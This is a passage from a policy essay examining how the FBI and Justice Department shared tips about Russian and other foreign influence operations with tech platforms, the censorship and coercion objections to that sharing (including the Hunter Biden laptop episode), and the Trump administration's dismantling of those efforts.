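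In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*, FBI director Christopher Wray argued that the seizures made "clear to the world" what the sites were. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's National Security Division, called them the department's third disruption of a Russian influence operation in two months, following actions such as the July seizure of domains behind fake X accounts. Exposure is a stronger justification than deterrence, because a reader who knows that Moscow is behind an article can discount it even if the site stays online. But publicity can also help the operators. SDA kept a list of Western reports about Doppelganger and presented them as proof that governments were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project".

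Exposure did far more damage to Tenet, which soon almost disappeared from the internet. It had depended on an American bank account, known founders, and commentators with reputations to protect, and RT could not replace these for a few dollars. Its reach had been modest for the price. Its nearly 2,000 videos drew about 16 million views on YouTube, or roughly one view for every 60 cents of RT's money. Bridgman, Abrahams and colleagues (2024), in *Russian Funding of US and Canadian Political Influencers*, found no evidence that Tenet had influenced politicians in Canada, where its founders came from.

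The commentators lost little. St. Denis reported that by 2026 Tim Pool had a place in the White House press pool and Benny Johnson had six million YouTube subscribers. Much of what they had made for Tenet resembled what they were already saying without Russian money, and they were free to continue.

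## How did officials justify the sharing, and how strong are the censorship objections?

The Justice Department made its legal case for the sharing in a memo of 12 July 2024, about two weeks after the Supreme Court decided *Murthy* without ruling on whether the FBI had acted lawfully. George Turner, an associate deputy attorney general, wrote the memo in response to a draft of the inspector general's report, and the inspector general's office published it as an appendix. Turner argued that foreign influence operations threaten national security and that Congress had recognized the value of government information in finding them. He said the Constitution allows the FBI to give companies that information if they decide what to do with it.

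### The official case

Turner relied on section 3369 of Title 50 of the US Code. In it, Congress found in 2019 that foreign adversaries were using social media to deepen tensions in American society, and that information from law enforcement and intelligence agencies was important in helping companies identify these operations. This supports the FBI's view that sharing was useful, but it doesn't direct the FBI to share. According to PolicyRisk's *Cooperative Actions to Detect and Counter Foreign Influence Operations*, the law mainly provided for an independent nonprofit center where companies and researchers would study covert foreign networks. The FBI's general authority to exchange such information with companies comes from Executive Order 12333, which governs US intelligence work.

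Turner cited two Supreme Court cases for the constitutional argument. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The courts in the Missouri lawsuit took their test of coercion or significant encouragement from *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a case about nursing homes. Turner concluded that the FBI could inform companies as long as it made clear that the choice was theirs.

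*Bantam Books* is a slightly unfavorable precedent for the FBI. The Rhode Island commission also claimed to be only giving advice, but the justices looked instead at what the distributors had reason to fear. A disclaimer therefore helps the government's case but does not settle it.

Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, defended the sharing publicly in August 2024 (*Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks at the 2024 American Bar*). She said that Russia was targeting swing-state voters and Iran was trying to influence the presidential race. The FBI would give companies information about the accounts responsible, she said, but it was "entirely up to companies what they do" with it. The Justice Department had just published a summary of its procedure, and Monaco argued that secrecy about this work creates distrust even when officials mean well.

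### What the procedure required

Under the February 2024 sharing procedure, FBI staff had to identify specific, credible facts before sending a company anything. Those facts had to support high confidence that the activity was part of an influence operation by a foreign government, a foreign non-state actor or a proxy for either. The report sent to the company had to include these facts. Supervisors reviewed the substance and legal basis before approving the disclosure.

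The high-confidence rule reduced the chance that the FBI would wrongly label an American as a foreign agent, but it probably delayed some warnings. Platforms might have found weaker tips useful too, because they can check doubtful leads against their own login records.

The inspector general called the procedure an improvement but said staff could still justify a disclosure with stock wording. Turner replied that the requirement for specific facts already prevented this. The inspector general kept the criticism in the final report.

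Every message also had to carry a standard notice that the FBI neither requested nor expected any particular action. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group that has long criticized jawboning, quotes a second assurance that the department "will not take any adverse action" over a company's response (*The Justice Department's new social media policies look promising for free speech*). FIRE's earlier *DOJ report* notes that the FBI also had to make clear it was not asking a company to change its terms of service. That rule addressed the Fifth Circuit's finding that the FBI had likely encouraged platforms to change their policies.

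On 3 September, the day before it announced the Doppelganger seizures, the Justice Department published the principles behind its wider strategy. Bloomberg's *DOJ Unveils Social Media Strategy to Combat Foreign Threats* (2024) describes two parts: tips about particular accounts or activity, and voluntary meetings where companies could ask questions and offer information. The detailed safeguards applied mainly to the tips. For the meetings, Turner's memo included only a promise that the FBI would respect the First Amendment.

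### Does the reasoning extend to AI developers?

The department wrote the procedure for social media companies. Its general policy manual is broader, allowing the department to alert "technology companies or other private sector entities" when foreign actors use their services to spread covert propaganda. It is a little unclear whether that covers AI developers, because an operator who drafts a post with a chatbot still has to publish it somewhere else.

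The rule against coercion would apply equally to AI developers, since *Blum* does not depend on what kind of company the government contacts. Information about the actors behind an operation would also be useful to an AI developer. For example, OpenAI could have found Doppelganger's accounts from the five email addresses used to sign up. The censorship objection is weaker for an AI developer than for a platform, because closing a chatbot account does not remove anything the public can already read.

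The privacy objection is stronger. Anyone can read a platform's public posts, but an AI developer holds private prompts, which may include drafts and ideas the user never meant to publish. A 1986 statute requires the FBI to get a warrant for stored messages, but how it applies to chatbot conversations is less settled. The sharing procedure does not resolve this because it covers what the FBI sends, not what a company might volunteer in return.

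Sharing information about the content of foreign influence campaigns would be especially risky. If the FBI told a developer that Russia planned to promote a certain theme, the developer would have to search the private conversations of everyone who wrote about the subject to find it, including Americans who sincerely held the same view. The developer could also make its model refuse the topic, which the public would be less likely to notice than a removed post. The exchanges that ODNI described in 2024 were about methods and authentication, and they mostly avoided these problems.

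### Actors, content and Americans' speech

FBI officials told the inspector general that they did not monitor social media content or investigate particular narratives. Critics could point to the hashtags the bureau sent companies in October 2020, and to a document from the same day about how Russian actors might behave around a book's publication.

The head of the Foreign Influence Task Force replied that "actor-driven" had never meant the FBI would not share content. He said the FBI started with a known foreign actor and then passed on what it knew of the actor's plans. Another official said companies had asked for themes so they could watch for them before elections. An FBI attorney took a stricter view, telling the inspector general that the bureau was working in a "risky legal space" and must provide only information about foreign accounts.

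The 2024 procedure departed from the attorney's position by covering particular posts and videos as well as accounts, if the FBI could attribute them to a foreign operation. Just Security's *Dept of Justice Promises to Declassify Standard Operating Procedure* called sharing content "particularly fraught" because it raised the same risks at issue in the *Murthy* lawsuit.

The difference between actor and content information matters when foreign accounts amplify Americans' posts. Suppose a Russian account reposts an American's complaint about aid to Ukraine. If the FBI gives the platform the account's handle, the platform can remove that account and leave the American's post alone. If the FBI gives it only a hashtag, the platform can't use that to tell the two apart. The censorship objection is therefore serious for content information and fairly weak for actor information, though it is stronger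 when the actor is a "proxy," who may be an American with First Amendment rights.

### Were companies free to refuse?

Aaron Terr, FIRE's director of public advocacy, compared an FBI flag to a boss asking an employee to stay late, which the employee knows isn't really a request. The FBI can investigate a company, and other parts of the government can regulate it, so even a polite message might carry a threat.

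Officials answered that companies did refuse. A Justice Department attorney told the inspector general that companies had not been afraid to push back and insist on legal process. FBI records from 2020 confirm that some companies declined to act, but they do not show how free a smaller company with no legal team would have felt to refuse.

The department's own language also undercut its assurances. Turner quoted a congressional finding that companies "have a responsibility to detect and facilitate the removal" of covert foreign networks, as well as the task force's founding strategy, which included providing "actionable direction" to companies. A company lawyer reading this might doubt that the FBI expected nothing from them. FIRE similarly asked how voluntary sharing would remain when officials thought the threat was severe, if the department considered it "critical".

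Critics also cited an August 2024 letter to Congress in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the Biden administration had pressured Facebook to censor posts about COVID-19. His complaint is relevant to the wider argument about informal government pressure on platforms, but it did not concern FBI tips about foreign accounts.

The court record supports the claim of coercion less than critics suggest. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, points out that the Supreme Court said many of the trial judge's factual findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous". The majority also observed that platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts. There is little evidence that the FBI's election tips forced removals, though a rule against reprisals was still worth having.

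### The Hunter Biden laptop

Conservative critics relied most on an episode from October 2020, when Donald Trump was president. The New York Post published a story based on files from Hunter Biden's laptop. Twitter blocked links to it, and Facebook halved its distribution for a week. The House Judiciary Committee's *Election Interference* (2024), a Republican staff report published six days before the 2024 election, accuses the FBI of having "prebunked" the story by teaching companies to expect a Russian operation.

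The committee obtained internal company records that support part of this charge. In September 2020 a Facebook employee wrote that government partners saw a risk of a hack-and-leak operation (the theft and publication of material), probably involving "real or manufactured evidence" about the Biden family and Ukraine. According to Microsoft's notes, the FBI warned companies a week before publication that such a story was likely. When it appeared, one Facebook employee wrote that it looked like "exactly the hack/leak scenario we'd expected".

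The FBI had held the laptop since late 2019 and, according to the committee, had authenticated it. After the story broke, an FBI agent inadvertently confirmed to Twitter that the laptop was real. The bureau later told companies it had no indication of Russian disinformation but did not reveal that it had the device. The laptop was evidence in an ongoing investigation, so the FBI had an ordinary reason to stay silent. But it had helped create the companies' suspicion and knew more than anyone else about whether that suspicion was justified.

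The committee went beyond its evidence when it claimed that the FBI led companies to believe the allegations were Russian disinformation. The warning recorded at Facebook left open the possibility that the evidence was real, and hacked documents can be genuine. The committee also blamed the companies, quoting a message in which Nick Clegg, then a Facebook executive, wrote that the decision could "colour" how an incoming Biden administration saw the company. That message suggests Facebook had its own motive. The records in the committee's summary do not show the FBI asking anyone to suppress the story.

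Even so, this is the best example of how a warning can harm lawful speech without an order or a threat. The 2024 rules might not have prevented a repeat, because the FBI gave many of its 2020 warnings in meetings, which the detailed procedure did not clearly cover. Written tips had to meet a high-confidence test, and a forecast that some unknown actor might leak documents could hardly have met it.

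### Secrecy, and the case for doing more

The full sharing procedure stayed classified, so outsiders had only the department's summary. The inspector general had recommended telling the public more, partly because a former senior official feared that misunderstandings would damage the department's credibility.

FIRE welcomed the summary and the September principles as a step in the right direction, but wanted Congress to require openness about the messages themselves. Its model bill, the SMART Act, would make the government disclose when federal employees contact social media companies about content on their platforms. It addresses the main weakness of the department's approach, which is that the public can read the rules but can't see whether officials follow them. Immediate disclosure could alert a foreign operator under investigation, but the tips were already unclassified, so the FBI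 could probably have published many of them after a delay.

Other critics thought the government was too cautious. Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued in a statement on Vote Smart that cooperation between the government and companies was the best defense because it let them combine different sets of data. He added that the government had long warned Americans when foreign intelligence services were secretly targeting them. The FBI's 2023 pause, which went further than the injunction required, supports Warner's view.

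### What the Trump administration did

President Trump acted on the censorship objection on his first day back in office. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025), forbids federal employees to engage in or facilitate conduct that would unconstitutionally abridge Americans' speech. The Constitution already prohibited such conduct, and the order did not ban tips about foreign accounts or close any office. It also directed the attorney general to investigate the government's conduct over the previous four years, a period that began after the laptop episode.

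Two weeks later, on 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force in the Justice Department's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025). Her stated reasons, in the passage quoted by FARA.us, were to free resources and end "risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion". The passage does not mention censorship. Bondi also limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which would have made one of the two charges in the Tenet case harder to bring.

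CISA reduced its election work in the same months. In February it put staff who had worked on election security and disinformation on leave while it reviewed that work. It then stopped funding the center that state and local election offices had used to share warnings about cyberattacks. The center dealt mostly with securing election systems, so the objection to policing speech hardly applied to it.

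In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismantled most of the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Her office said in a fact sheet that it did so because other offices already did the same monitoring and the previous administration had used the center "to justify the suppression of free speech". A reply in Just Security argued that the center had never recommended censoring a source or told citizens what to believe. Under a 2019 law, the center cannot formally close until 2028. Emerson Brooking of DFRLab said that Gabbard was ending it "in all but name" and disputed that its work was redundant, according to Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million*.

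The censorship charge is weakest against ODNI's public warnings because, unlike private tips, the public could challenge them. For example, anyone who doubted that Russia was behind the fake Pennsylvania ballot video could say so.

The Trump administration cited the *Murthy* settlement in support of its position in March 2026, when the Justice Department announced that the agreement implemented Trump's order. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office described it in *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* as a restraint on "the federal government", though it binds only three agencies. DiResta argues that once Trump took office, both sides stood to gain from a document that seemed to confirm the plaintiffs' story. She is not a neutral observer, since critics of the sharing had also attacked her research on election rumors, but the decree's text supports her reading.

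For the November 2026 midterms, the law still allowed agencies to warn companies about foreign operations. But the FBI unit that had led contact with the companies no longer existed, and the bureau does not appear to have announced a replacement or a new round of regular meetings. ODNI maintained that other intelligence offices were still watching for foreign influence, but it did not describe any regular way for their findings to reach platforms or AI developers. Companies could still investigate on their own and share leads with each other, as OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had done with Storm-2035 in 2024.
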